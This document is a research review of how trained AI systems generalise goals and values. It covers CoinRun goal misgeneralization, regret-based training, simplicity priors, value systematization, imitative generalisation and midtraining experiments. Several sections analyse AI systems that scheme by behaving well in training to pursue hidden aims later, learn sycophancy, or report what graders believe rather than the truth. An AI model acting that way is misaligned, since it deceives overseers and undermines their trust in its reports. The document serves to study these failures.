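A common model of choice is noisy rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. If coffee is worth one unit more to Maya than tea, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time. If it is worth one unit less, she chooses it 27 per cent of the time. Ten mornings of coffee then favour the hypothesis that she prefers coffee by about 22,000 to 1, which breaks the tie. But if she oversleeps on ten mornings, the same calculation favours the hypothesis that she prefers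 missing the train by 22,000 to 1. Noisy rationality can account for random slips, but it leads to badly wrong conclusions when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly.

A believer in inference to the best explanation might try to identify someone's goal from how they made a choice. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been betting very confidently. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two processes lead to the same action. Someone who could read her algorithm would see whether it calculates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are good or when they are bad.

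Reading the algorithm helps only if the reader knows what its parts represent, and the parts of a human brain are not labelled. Still, the idea that goals help to cause behaviour is an explanatory assumption in Woodward's sense, and it counts against the indifferent account, on which Maya would keep drinking coffee in the morning even if she came to hate it. It does not count against the contrary account, because reversing a contrary person's wants would reverse her behaviour too.

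To rule out the contrary account, we must also assume that people generally do what serves their goals. Background knowledge offers some support for this, since evolution is unlikely to have preserved creatures that always chose what was worst for them. But that argument equates what is good for people with what evolution favoured, and as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, human goals are not evolution's goals. They compare the problem to Hume's claim that facts about what is never settle what ought to be. The comparison seems right, because explaining a choice can narrow down the mechanism behind it, but deciding which parts of that mechanism are wants and which are errors requires a judgement about what is good for the person.

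### The coin at the end of the level

Developers who train a system with rewards don't have to infer the reward function, because they wrote it, but they don't know which goal the system will pursue after training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations that this goal can differ from the one the rewards were meant to teach.

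Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

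The reward function was correct, and the agents had not lost their skills. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the likelihood ratio between them was 1. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably. Those levels distinguished the two goals, just as the ducks on lawns distinguished the two rules about birds and made the true one the shorter description after about 350 photographs.

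How varied the training data must be differs from case to case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, it kept relying on location until they varied the cheese's position over quite a large area.

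The agents could have learned other goals that fit the training levels just as well, such as "go to the wall". To test this, the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether or not there was a coin made no discernible difference. The agent's actions therefore followed a different substitute for the coin than its critic's estimates did.

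In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training data did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, so something in the network or the training method favoured colour.

These results fit the idea that networks learn simple goals, since an agent that only goes right need not recognise a coin. But Langosco and colleagues did not measure the complexity of either goal, and they suggest that an agent may also learn a substitute because it gives feedback more often than the real goal does. In one game, an agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, and the agent learned to collect them. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to gather all of them before opening the last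 chests, although it could use only half.

Saying that an agent has the goal of going right also requires an assumption. Langosco and colleagues count a system as goal-directed if its path is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of arbitrary fixed rules. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99 per cent probability that an agent was goal-directed when it went to where its target had been in training, and a 7 per cent probability for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started from somewhere else. The calculation requires a model of how goal-seekers behave, and a popular choice is noisy rationality. So an observer who attributes a goal to a machine relies on the same kind of assumption as one who attributes a preference to Maya.

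### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the lesson of CoinRun into a general result. Let S be the set of conditions under which training takes place, let U be the score that training rewards, and let Ũ be some other score. The training environment is ambiguous between the two if, in every condition in S, exactly the same policies are best for both:

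$$\text{for every }\sigma\in S:\quad \arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[\tilde U]$$

Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. Here 𝔼[U] is the average score of a system that follows policy π in condition σ. The two scores diverge substantially if, in some condition outside S, every policy that is best for Ũ is very bad for U.

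Suppose a training environment S is ambiguous between a goal U and a substantially divergent goal Ũ, and training may produce any system that is optimal in S. According to the lemma, training may then produce a system that competently pursues Ũ in new conditions and does very badly as measured by U.

The proof uses a system that always does what is best for Ũ. In every training condition, what is best for Ũ is also best for U, so the system gets the highest possible score, and training may therefore produce it. In the condition where the scores diverge, the system still does what is best for Ũ, and so scores very badly on U.

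Friedl and colleagues give an example similar to that of the assistant whose graders approved only of true answers. A system learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels, all of which are correct in training. It may have learned to report whether code is correct or to report what the engineer would say, and these differ only when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues conclude that a training method that does not favor any system over others that do equally well in training cannot guarantee an honest one, even when the feedback is perfect.

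The problem is worse if the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, because a system that learns to predict the mistakes scores higher than one that reports the truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that in this case, under some technical conditions, every system with the best possible training score says what the engineer would say.

The lemma's practical importance depends on its assumption of indifference. It establishes only that training may go wrong, and real training methods are not indifferent. If honesty takes 200 bits to specify and imitating the engineer takes 260, a learner that favours short programs will be honest, and the lemma will not apply to it. But Friedl and colleagues define indifference relative to what the developers know, so the developers would need some reason to think that the learner's bias favours the right goal, and CoinRun shows that it may not.

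The lemma also concerns training that depends only on a system's behaviour. Developers would have more evidence if they could examine what the system computes, as one might read Alice's algorithm. The same ambiguity arises when developers fine-tune a language model on answers that several motives would produce.

Still, this ambiguity is milder than the one about Maya. The three accounts of her habit agree in every possible situation, so no observation could separate them. Honesty and imitation of the engineer lead to different behavior in some situations, as do "get the coin" and "go right", so one solution is to find those situations and train on them.

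### Searching for the levels that matter

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find situations where the intended goal and a wrong goal lead to different behavior, without knowing in advance which wrong goal a system might learn.

Standard training optimizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels, and rare levels hardly affect that average. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 999 of 1,000 levels. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Real training stops a little short of perfection, so it might produce this mouse, which would fail almost every time in mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

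Abdel Sadek and colleagues replace the average with regret, the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could earn in the same levels. They train the agent against an adversary, an automatic procedure that chooses the mix of levels Λ with the highest regret:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda)-V(\pi;\Lambda)\Big]$$

V is average reward. A mouse that ignores the cheese has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for it.

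In theory, this solves the problem. An agent that can see the whole level could act optimally in each one, so the lowest possible regret is zero. If training gets within 0.01 of that, the agent's regret is at most 0.01 on every mix of levels in the space, including whatever mix it meets after training. Choosing the levels where the agent earns least would not work, because the adversary would pick mazes with no route to the cheese, where every policy earns nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, and for most training mixes about 80 per cent of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable. The agents did poorly even in ordinary mazes.

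They tested regret-based training in three small grid worlds and varied the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the substitute. The last column of the table gives the share of these levels that standard training needed to reliably teach the intended goal.

| Grid world | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Share needed by standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% |
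| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Regret-based methods usually needed far fewer levels that distinguished the goals. With the cheese in the corner, all of them succeeded when such levels made up 1 per cent of the total. The most successful method, ACCEL, stores high-regret levels and makes small random changes to them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave it exact regret values, it was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. In the world with the dish, when distinguishing levels were very rare, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training gave worse results than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

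The methods failed mainly when distinguishing levels were too rare or absent. The weaker adversaries seldom found the rare ones, and if there were none, even ACCEL failed unless its random changes could create some, for example by moving the cheese.

The other failure came from estimating regret. Calculating regret exactly requires a program that solves each level, which is rarely available outside toy problems, so the researchers also tried estimating the most an agent could earn in a level as the best reward it had ever earned there. Suppose an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero but its true regret is two chests, so the adversary skips a level it should choose. In the keys-and-chests environment, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than standard training.

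### More evidence, same prior

Regret-based training changes the data but not the agent's inductive bias. In Bayesian terms, it adds levels in which the likelihood ratio between the two goals is not 1.

One experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues separates the effects of data and bias. In the world with the dish, the network normally received the dish's position on six input channels and the cheese's position on one, which biased it slightly towards learning to find the dish. With a single channel for the dish, every method was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Extra channels made standard training much more likely to teach the wrong goal but had little effect on regret-based training. The bias mattered much less once the adversary had found more distinguishing levels.

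As Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, this remedy works only if developers can train on the distinguishing situations and the reward in those situations is correct. Both conditions are easy to meet in a maze. In the code example, however, the distinguishing situations are the ones where the engineer is wrong. If the engineer's verdicts supply the reward, an honest system will appear to have high regret on the flawed code that the engineer approves. The adversary will keep choosing such code, and training will teach the system to approve it too.

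Some methods try to do without rewards in the new situations. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then continued to learn without reward information on levels with the coin elsewhere. It learned to go for the coin. Since no reward in those later levels favoured the coin, the preference must have come from the learning method. That method could help with code that no engineer can judge, but only if its bias happens to favour the truth over the engineer's opinion.

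## What each view predicts about values outside the training data

Any forecast of how values will generalize depends on a theory of the learner's inductive bias, and the four views of simplicity and explanation lead to different forecasts. Even people who think simplicity captures good explanation make conflicting forecasts, because they disagree about which values are simple.

### Seeing past the graders' mistakes

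The hopeful forecast starts from the observation that human feedback is mostly right. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that feedback comes so close to rewarding human values that adopting those values is the simplest way to fit the feedback.

A two-part code shows how this could work. If graders misjudge 5 per cent of an assistant's answers at random, the mistakes add 0.286 bits per verdict to the code, and memorising them would save no more than it did for the lamp's faulty sensor. The shortest description of the feedback is therefore that graders reward good answers but sometimes make mistakes. A learner that adopts this description will not repeat those mistakes in new situations.

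The forecast also requires the intended values to have a short description. Harris and colleagues suggest that they may have one for a language model, because it has already learned concepts such as honesty from human writing. They cite 2023 experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers avoided some of the weaker model's errors. The strong model did better still if it had first trained on unlabelled material related to the task, as one would expect if familiarity with a concept shortens its description.

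But Harris and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes with a common cause are different. Their example is sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Suppose the graders' 5 per cent of mistakes are all approvals of false answers that match their own opinions. Adding the clause "but agree with the grader's opinions" might take 40 bits, and it would save 0.286 bits per verdict. After 140 verdicts the clause would have saved more bits than it takes, and the saving would grow with every further verdict. The hopeful argument is therefore good for scattered errors but poor for shared ones, which graders with the same blind spots will often make.

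### When a simpler substitute wins

On the pessimistic view, human values are too complicated for a simplicity bias to favour them. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that following human values may require many particular rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions, while a rough heuristic that complies in most training cases can be much simpler. They argue that training might produce the heuristic even if the feedback contains no mistakes and only one way of behaving fits it perfectly.

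Their argument uses singular learning theory, the account of Bayesian learning on networks. Let u be a simple solution that fits the data slightly worse than v, a complicated one. The average loss per example is ℓ. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity, and it is lower for solutions in broad regions of parameter space, where small changes to the parameters hardly matter. After n examples, the log odds between the region U around u and the region V around v are roughly

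$$\log\frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)}\;\approx\;[\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)]\log n\;-\;n\,[\ell(u)-\ell(v)]$$

The first term favours the simple solution and grows slowly. The second favours the accurate one and grows in proportion to the data. The simple solution stays ahead as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n}<\frac{\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)}{\ell(u)-\ell(v)}$$

If the complexities differ by 50 and the losses by 0.01, with natural logarithms, the right-hand side is 5,000 and the accurate solution becomes favored after about 54,500 examples. If the heuristic fails so rarely that the losses differ by only 0.001, the change comes after about 670,000 examples. The penalty for complexity grows with the data here, whereas in the bird example it was a fixed number of bits, and this growth delays the change further.

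With enough data, this calculation always favours the accurate solution over the heuristic. But developers may stop training before then, or undo the result later. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that methods for shrinking a model to run on a phone or a robot tend to sacrifice some accuracy to reduce complexity, which could favour the heuristic again.

Gradient descent does not necessarily follow this formula, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers learning a regression task behaved much as it suggests, approaching a simpler solution early in training and ending at a more complex one. However, the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one had memorised the training problems. The experiments therefore support the mechanism but not the pessimism, because whether the mechanism does harm depends on which solution is simpler.

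That depends on what the learner already knows. *Alignment By Default* describes a hypothetical model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. In a sense the model contains everything about their values, but nobody could easily point to the part that represents those values. A model that already had a concept of what people value would need only a short pointer to it. If describing human values from scratch takes a million bits and the pointer takes 50, the relevant figure for that model is 50 bits.

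This makes the pessimistic prediction less convincing for systems that have learned from human writing than for a network that starts from nothing. But these systems also have a concept of what people approve of, and a goal that refers to that concept may be just as simple to specify as the intended one.

### The grader as the explanation

Christiano (2021), in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, considers an AI that makes money for its owner and also answers questions about the world. Its developers train it on questions that people can answer reliably. They want it to learn what Christiano calls the intended policy of honestly putting what it knows into words. It might instead learn an instrumental policy of giving whatever answer scores well, for example by predicting what a human would say. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger that nobody else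 foresees, only the intended policy will lead it to mention the merger.

Christiano reports that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expect some strategy to produce honest reporting in sufficiently capable models. One reason to doubt this is that an AI that works with people already has to predict them. It can reuse that ability to predict their answers, whereas honest reporting may require new machinery to translate its concepts into human language. In an invented example, both policies share a world-model of a billion bits. Predicting the human's answer adds 500 bits and honest translation adds 5,000, so the prior favours prediction by a factor of 2⁴⁵⁰⁰, even though the translator is a tiny part of the whole system.

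Predictable mistakes in the training answers make this problem worse, as with the engineer who approved code with subtle flaws. But training on flawless answers may still reward modelling the human. A reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that a question usually has many correct answers, and predicting which wording a person will choose takes a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks. Christiano suggested penalising an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another, but he was not sure this would solve the problem.

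Another danger is that an AI might follow a policy between these two, translating its knowledge into human concepts or observations and working out the answer from those. It would lose whatever the human concepts leave out. For example, a robot hand placed between the camera and a ball can look as if it is holding the ball, and an AI that reasons only from what a person would see might report that the hand is holding it.

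A learner with a better sense of explanation could easily be more prone to these problems, because the grader's judgement produced the verdicts. In Woodward's terms, changing the grader's belief while leaving the facts alone would change the verdict, but changing the facts in a way the grader could not notice would not. The best causal explanation of the feedback is therefore the grader's judgement, and the truth is part of that explanation only where it influenced the grader. What the grader meant to reward is a separate question, and the verdicts alone may not be enough to answer it.

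Still, a learner can know what explains the feedback without having it as a goal. A student can know exactly how an examiner marks essays and still try to write what is true. The argument shows that a model of the grader predicts reward well, so training can reinforce it, but it does not show that every capable learner will end up trying to please the grader.

Harris and colleagues try to use this explanation to improve training. In their method, each training prompt describes the evaluator of the answer, including the evaluator's flaws. After training, the developers describe an ideal evaluator instead. In a test with simple sums, the method cut the rate at which a model endorsed users' wrong answers from 48 to 22 per cent on average, though three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's sycophancy. The method still relies on a favourable inductive bias, because the model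 has to extrapolate from flawed evaluators to one that never appeared in training.

### Enough feedback, but not too much

The theory that Marty and colleagues tested on handwritten digits is compatible with all these predictions. In this theory, a learner drops a shortcut once it has enough data, and may drop the robust rule too once it has much more. The robust rule gives the shortest total description when the amount of data is between those two points.

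We can apply the same arithmetic to an assistant, again with invented numbers.

| Rule the assistant might learn | Length | Extra cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Give confident answers | 100 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Give true and helpful answers | 400 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Give answers these graders will approve | 1,400 bits | 0 bits |

The intended rule overtakes confidence after 300/0.25 = 1,200 verdicts, and predicting the graders overtakes the intended rule after 1,000/0.05 = 20,000. The worried forecast is therefore right with fewer than 1,200 verdicts, and the hopeful one is right between 1,200 and 20,000. With more than 20,000, the assistant learns to please its graders.

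The window can also vanish, leaving no amount of feedback at which the intended rule is the shortest. For example, suppose the assistant already understands people so well that predicting the graders takes only 450 bits. That rule then becomes shorter than the intended one after 1,000 verdicts, when the confidence rule is still shorter than both. More varied training can make the window start earlier by making the shortcut less accurate, and more accurate graders can make it end later. Nobody knows the real lengths for human values, so we can use the theory to decide what to measure, but not to determine which forecast is right.

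### Old values as special cases

Besides choosing between goals that fit its training data, a learner might simplify values it already has. In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) describes how an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler value with a wider scope. Ngo compares this to science, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, whose followers start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare.

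Simplicity competes here with what Ngo calls conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values and goals. Suppose an assistant has twenty values that each take 50 bits to state, or 1,000 bits in all. Fifteen of them follow from one general principle that takes 100 bits. Keeping the other five as separate values brings the total to 350 bits, and dropping them brings it to 100. A scientist whose theory contradicted five observations out of twenty would have to account for them, but only the system's conservatism and any training that still rewards the five leftover values protect them from being dropped.

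Simplifying an AI's values could have good or bad results. Ngo suggests that an AI that values human morality and coordination with other AIs might come to value benevolence towards all agents. One that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people. Training could reward both sets of values, and both simplifications save space. We also can't predict which result to expect from the length of the general value alone. Ngo argues that a value is simple if the agent can easily state it in the concepts it already uses to predict the world, and "maximising power" and "maximising human flourishing" may both be fairly short in those terms.

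The process can also run in reverse, which Ngo calls value concretization. An AI that values acquiring resources might come to value only money after fine-tuning in settings where money is the only resource. Concretization could make a system safer. If an AI behaves well only to further a hidden aim, and that aim rarely affects what it does, training may remove the aim and leave the good behaviour.

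AI systems may systematise their values less than moral philosophers do. People rarely try to systematise their tastes in food, for example. Ngo also thinks that large networks have less need than human brains to save space, and that gradient descent usually changes a network's values slowly. But weight decay and similar techniques push networks towards simplicity, and developers may add more of them because they help models generalise.

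One commenter objected that an agent that values X, Y and Z has no reason to start valuing some W that generates them. It could use W as a guide and keep checking it against the original values. Ngo replied that the original values often conflict or give no answer in a new case, while a more general value does give one. This is a good reason to want some way of resolving conflicts, but a weaker reason to give up the original values where they are clear, as when someone who valued honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian and starts lying whenever it is useful. An agent could also resolve each conflict by adding an exception. Ngo agrees that the idea is speculative, and it predicts the direction in which values will change more definitely than which values the agent will end up with.

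### Counting goals

If priors should depend on a theory's content, then the length of a goal's description matters less than how we divide up the possible goals. One example is an argument about schemers, which are AIs that behave well in training because doing so will help them pursue some other goal later. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack this argument, which they found in a report by AI risk researcher Joe Carlsmith. The argument is that there are more ways to be a schemer than a non-schemer, because schemers can have a wide variety of goals, whereas a non-schemer's goals must be benign.

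If one intended goal and 999 ulterior goals would all lead to the same behaviour in training, assigning each goal equal probability makes scheming 99.9 per cent likely. Treating "pursues the intended goal" and "schemes" as two equally probable theories instead makes scheming 50 per cent likely. The difference comes entirely from how we group the goals, just as the odds between Copernicus and Ptolemy depended on whether Tycho's system counted as a separate theory.

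Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference altogether. Belrose later said that if any version could save the counting argument, it would be Huemer's, combined with "goal realism", the view that a goal is a real thing inside a system, beyond its patterns of behaviour. Someone who accepts both might spread probability evenly over the possible goals.

Even a goal realist should hesitate to predict a network's goal by counting the possible goals. Because a network's parameters determine its goal, Huemer's rule assigns equal probabilities to parameter settings rather than to goals. The probability of each goal then depends on the share of settings that produce it. A thousand possible ulterior goals might together occupy less of the parameter space than the intended one, or far more. On this view, counting goals cannot replace finding out how they arise in networks.

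### Borrowing a human prior

If good explanation involves more than simplicity, a learner with only a simplicity bias will often generalize from its training data in ways that people would find absurd. One remedy is to have the learner use human judgements of plausibility. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains one such proposal, by Christiano.

Barnes's example is a set of labelled photographs, D, in which every husky is on snow. The developers want labels for another set, D′, in which some huskies are on grass. A network may well learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a photograph mean "husky". A person who had never heard of huskies would find it far more plausible that "husky" means the large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. Both rules fit D perfectly, so only a prior can separate them, and the aim is to use the person's prior.

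Let z be a set of written instructions for labelling photographs. The procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various instructions are, and a model learns to imitate those judgements. This gives P_H(z), the human prior.
2. People judge how likely a label y is for a photograph x if the instructions z are correct. A model learns to imitate these judgements too, which gives P_H(y | x, z).
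3. A search finds the instructions that score best on plausibility and fit to D together. As the search reaches new kinds of instructions, people judge those as well and both models train on the results.
4. People use the winning instructions, z*, to label a sample of photographs from D′. A final model learns from these labels and handles the rest of D′.

The search in the third step maximises

$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y\mid x,z)\Big]$$

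This is Bayes' rule with a human prior and human likelihoods. If people consider the fluffy-dog instructions 10,000 times as plausible as the white-pixel ones, and both fit D equally well, the fluffy-dog instructions are favoured by 10,000 to 1. In practice, people would compare pairs of instructions instead of stating probabilities. The models only imitate people on material like their training data, so the step from snow to grass relies on human judgement.

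For values and honesty, D would contain questions that people can answer and D′ questions that they can't. The final model would answer as a person would after learning everything the data can teach. In the case of the engineer who misses subtle flaws in code, z* might explain how to find them. People rely on normative assumptions when they judge whether an account of someone's wants is plausible, so the procedure also gives the learner something like the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing.

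The difficulties mostly concern z. Searching through long texts is hard because gradient descent doesn't apply to them directly, although a model could learn to imitate how people come up with hypotheses. A text that held everything a powerful system knew would also be far too long for people to read, so they would need other AI systems to help find and check the relevant parts.

The most serious difficulty is that some knowledge may not be possible to put into words. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label photographs by following written calculations, pixel by pixel. The task would be much easier with a neural network whose parts were annotated with labels such as "detects floppy ears", so z could be an annotated network. But someone could label a part that detects snow as a "husky detector", and the annotated network would fit D just as well. To catch the error, human judges would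 have to notice that this part responds without any input from the parts for ears, tail or fur. For a subject like protein folding, it is unclear what annotations would let a person catch such errors.

Christiano later came to think the method will sometimes need a neural network to translate between a model's internal representations and human language. That brings back many of the problems of training an AI to answer questions honestly, since the translator may output what people expect to hear. People's prejudices would also enter through the prior. The proposal is still the clearest statement of what it would take to replace a network's prior with ours, though Barnes describes it as more a research proposal than an algorithm.

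### If simplicity is only a name for a bias

Sceptics about simplicity can reject all general forecasts of this kind. They hold that what counts as simple differs between a universal machine, a file compressor and a network's parameters, and that there is no special reason to use any one of these measures to predict which values a system learns.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) shows that reward alone tells us little about what an AI will be motivated by. Training strengthens whatever computations lead to rewarded behaviour, and very different motivations can produce that behaviour equally well. An AI might seek reward itself, behave well to gain influence for some long-term aim, or have a set of narrow drives that together earn full reward. If the reward is flawed, the motivations developers intended earn less than these alternatives. The intended motivations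 may still survive, because training seldom finds the behaviour with the highest possible reward.

Other biases then matter, and they pull in different directions:

- A bias towards simple goals favours a single general aim, such as reward or long-term power, because it can guide behaviour in every situation.
- A bias towards fast computation favours the patchwork, since narrow habits need less reasoning. It also favours seeking reward over scheming, which involves an extra step of thought.
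- Disuse may weaken a hidden aim that never affects behaviour in training, leaving the pursuit of reward as an end in itself.
- Earlier training on human writing, or on a document that describes the intended values, may favour those values.

The essay compares its forecast to a draw from a probability distribution rather than picking a single winner. That seems wise, since nobody knows how strong each bias is. To find out, researchers would have to measure the biases separately for each kind of network and training, as experiments on fine-tuned language models have begun to do. The example of the mouse and the dish shows why such measurements matter. Extra input channels for the dish made standard training more likely to teach the wrong goal, even though they made neither goal simpler to describe in English.

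### What would count against each view

Several of these forecasts agree about easy cases, so the useful tests are those in which they differ.

| View | Prediction outside the training data | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity captures explanation, and the intended values are simple | Learners ignore scattered errors in feedback and keep the intended values | Learners adopt substitutes even when feedback is nearly perfect and they already have the right concepts |
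| Simplicity captures explanation, and the intended values are complex | A simpler substitute wins until there is a great deal of data, and may return when developers shrink the model | Learners acquire detailed values from few examples and keep them after shrinking |
| Simplicity captures explanation, and the shortest account describes the grader | Answers follow the grader's beliefs where these are false, increasingly so as models get better at predicting people | Models that predict graders well still give true answers that the graders would reject |
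| Priors should follow what a theory says | The odds between goals depend on how goals arise in a network | The length of a goal's description predicts what networks learn, even where the shares of parameter space point the other way |
| Explanation is more than simplicity | Networks rely on accidental features of the training data unless they have a human-shaped prior | Networks with only a simplicity bias extend their values as people would, or a human prior makes no difference |
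| Simplicity is only a name for a particular bias | What a system learns varies with its design, earlier training and training method, with no general rule | One measure of simplicity, fixed in advance, predicts the learned values across many kinds of system |

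## What experiments on language models show about how trained values spread

Nobody can write down human values exactly, so it is hard to test how well a model has learned them. Researchers have instead trained language models on simpler values and habits of their own choosing, then measured how far these spread.

A model trained on examples of bad medical advice may act as if it had inferred a reason behind them, for instance that the assistant it is playing wants to hurt people, and then behave badly wherever such a character would. Or it may give bad answers mainly to questions that resemble the medical ones. A learner that favours good explanations should act more on inferred reasons.

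Most of the experiments use the same stages of training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Midtraining continues with documents, such as articles and stories, that developers chose or wrote for a purpose. Fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of an assistant answering users, and reinforcement learning rewards good answers. Developers can therefore put a reason for the assistant's behavior in the midtraining documents and leave it out of the fine-tuning examples.

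### A dispatcher with two possible motives

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can either maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew or follow the Charter, a set of rules that never mention price and that favour, for example, crews with fewer voyages this year.

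Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control group on unrelated text. All of them were then trained on 8,192 assignments in which following the Charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In one assignment, only a crew called Kest has enough skill for the voyage, and Kest is also the cheapest, at 405 coins. The answer is Kest, with no reason given. Two goals fit every example, as in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

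The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the motives led to different choices. The table gives results for GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, after 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of midtraining. Each cell shows how often the model chose the Charter's crew and how often it chose the cheapest one. Otherwise, it chose another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

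| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Unrelated | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, models followed the motive in their documents 90 and 92 per cent of the time. The control model leaned towards profit. A simplicity bias could explain that, since "choose the lowest total" is much shorter than the Charter, but so could the amount of business writing in its pretraining data.

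Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut the Charter model's rate of following the Charter from 90 to 13 per cent, and the profit model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew from 92 to 46 per cent. Baines and colleagues describe both preferences as reversed, but the profit model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the crew the Charter prescribed. Giving the Charter model about five times as many documents raised its rate of following the Charter only from 13 to 17 per cent.

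Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining is not robust, but a two-part code suggests that the Charter model's switch to profit was reasonable. If the dispatcher follows the Charter, the 164 examples are exceptions, and listing where they occur takes more than 1,100 bits. If the dispatcher maximises profit, there are no exceptions. Profit therefore gives the shorter total description, unless the documents made the Charter more than 1,100 bits shorter to encode than profit. Profit is also the better explanation, because it accounts for every choice. The profit model's behaviour fits this reasoning less well, since 164 examples that favoured the Charter should have moved it away from profit just as decisively.

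The Charter model's new preference also depended on price. Before the change, the model followed the Charter no matter how much more the Charter's crew charged. Afterwards, it followed the Charter less and less as the price difference grew. That looks more like a compromise between two motives than a complete switch to one of them.

However, the model hardly changed in conversation. With or without the 164 examples, it knew the Charter's rules about equally well and was about equally likely to say that it preferred following rules to making a profit. A model that had inferred it was a profit-seeker might be expected to say so, but the fine-tuning answers contained only crew names, so they may have changed how it assigned crews without changing how it talked about itself. Either way, asking the model about its values would have been a poor way to predict its crew assignments.

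### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated

In another experiment, all the fine-tuning examples followed the Charter, but only five of its seven rules for choosing which crew gets a voyage ever affected the answer. The other two, a limit on voyages per week and a preference for crews with more deferrals this quarter, appeared only in the midtraining documents. A model that had inferred that the dispatcher follows the Charter should apply all seven.

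The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, even without Charter documents. On voyages that depended on the other two rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent, and raised the rate for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains were smaller when the documents only described those two rules and didn't include worked examples of them.

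In a test related to the experiment with ambiguous examples, the usual Charter documents raised Charter-following in Gemma 3 12B from 22 to 65 per cent, while documents without worked examples raised it only to 37 per cent. Much of the effect of midtraining therefore seems to come from documents that resemble the task, as the similarity account predicts. Descriptions alone still produced a 15-point rise.

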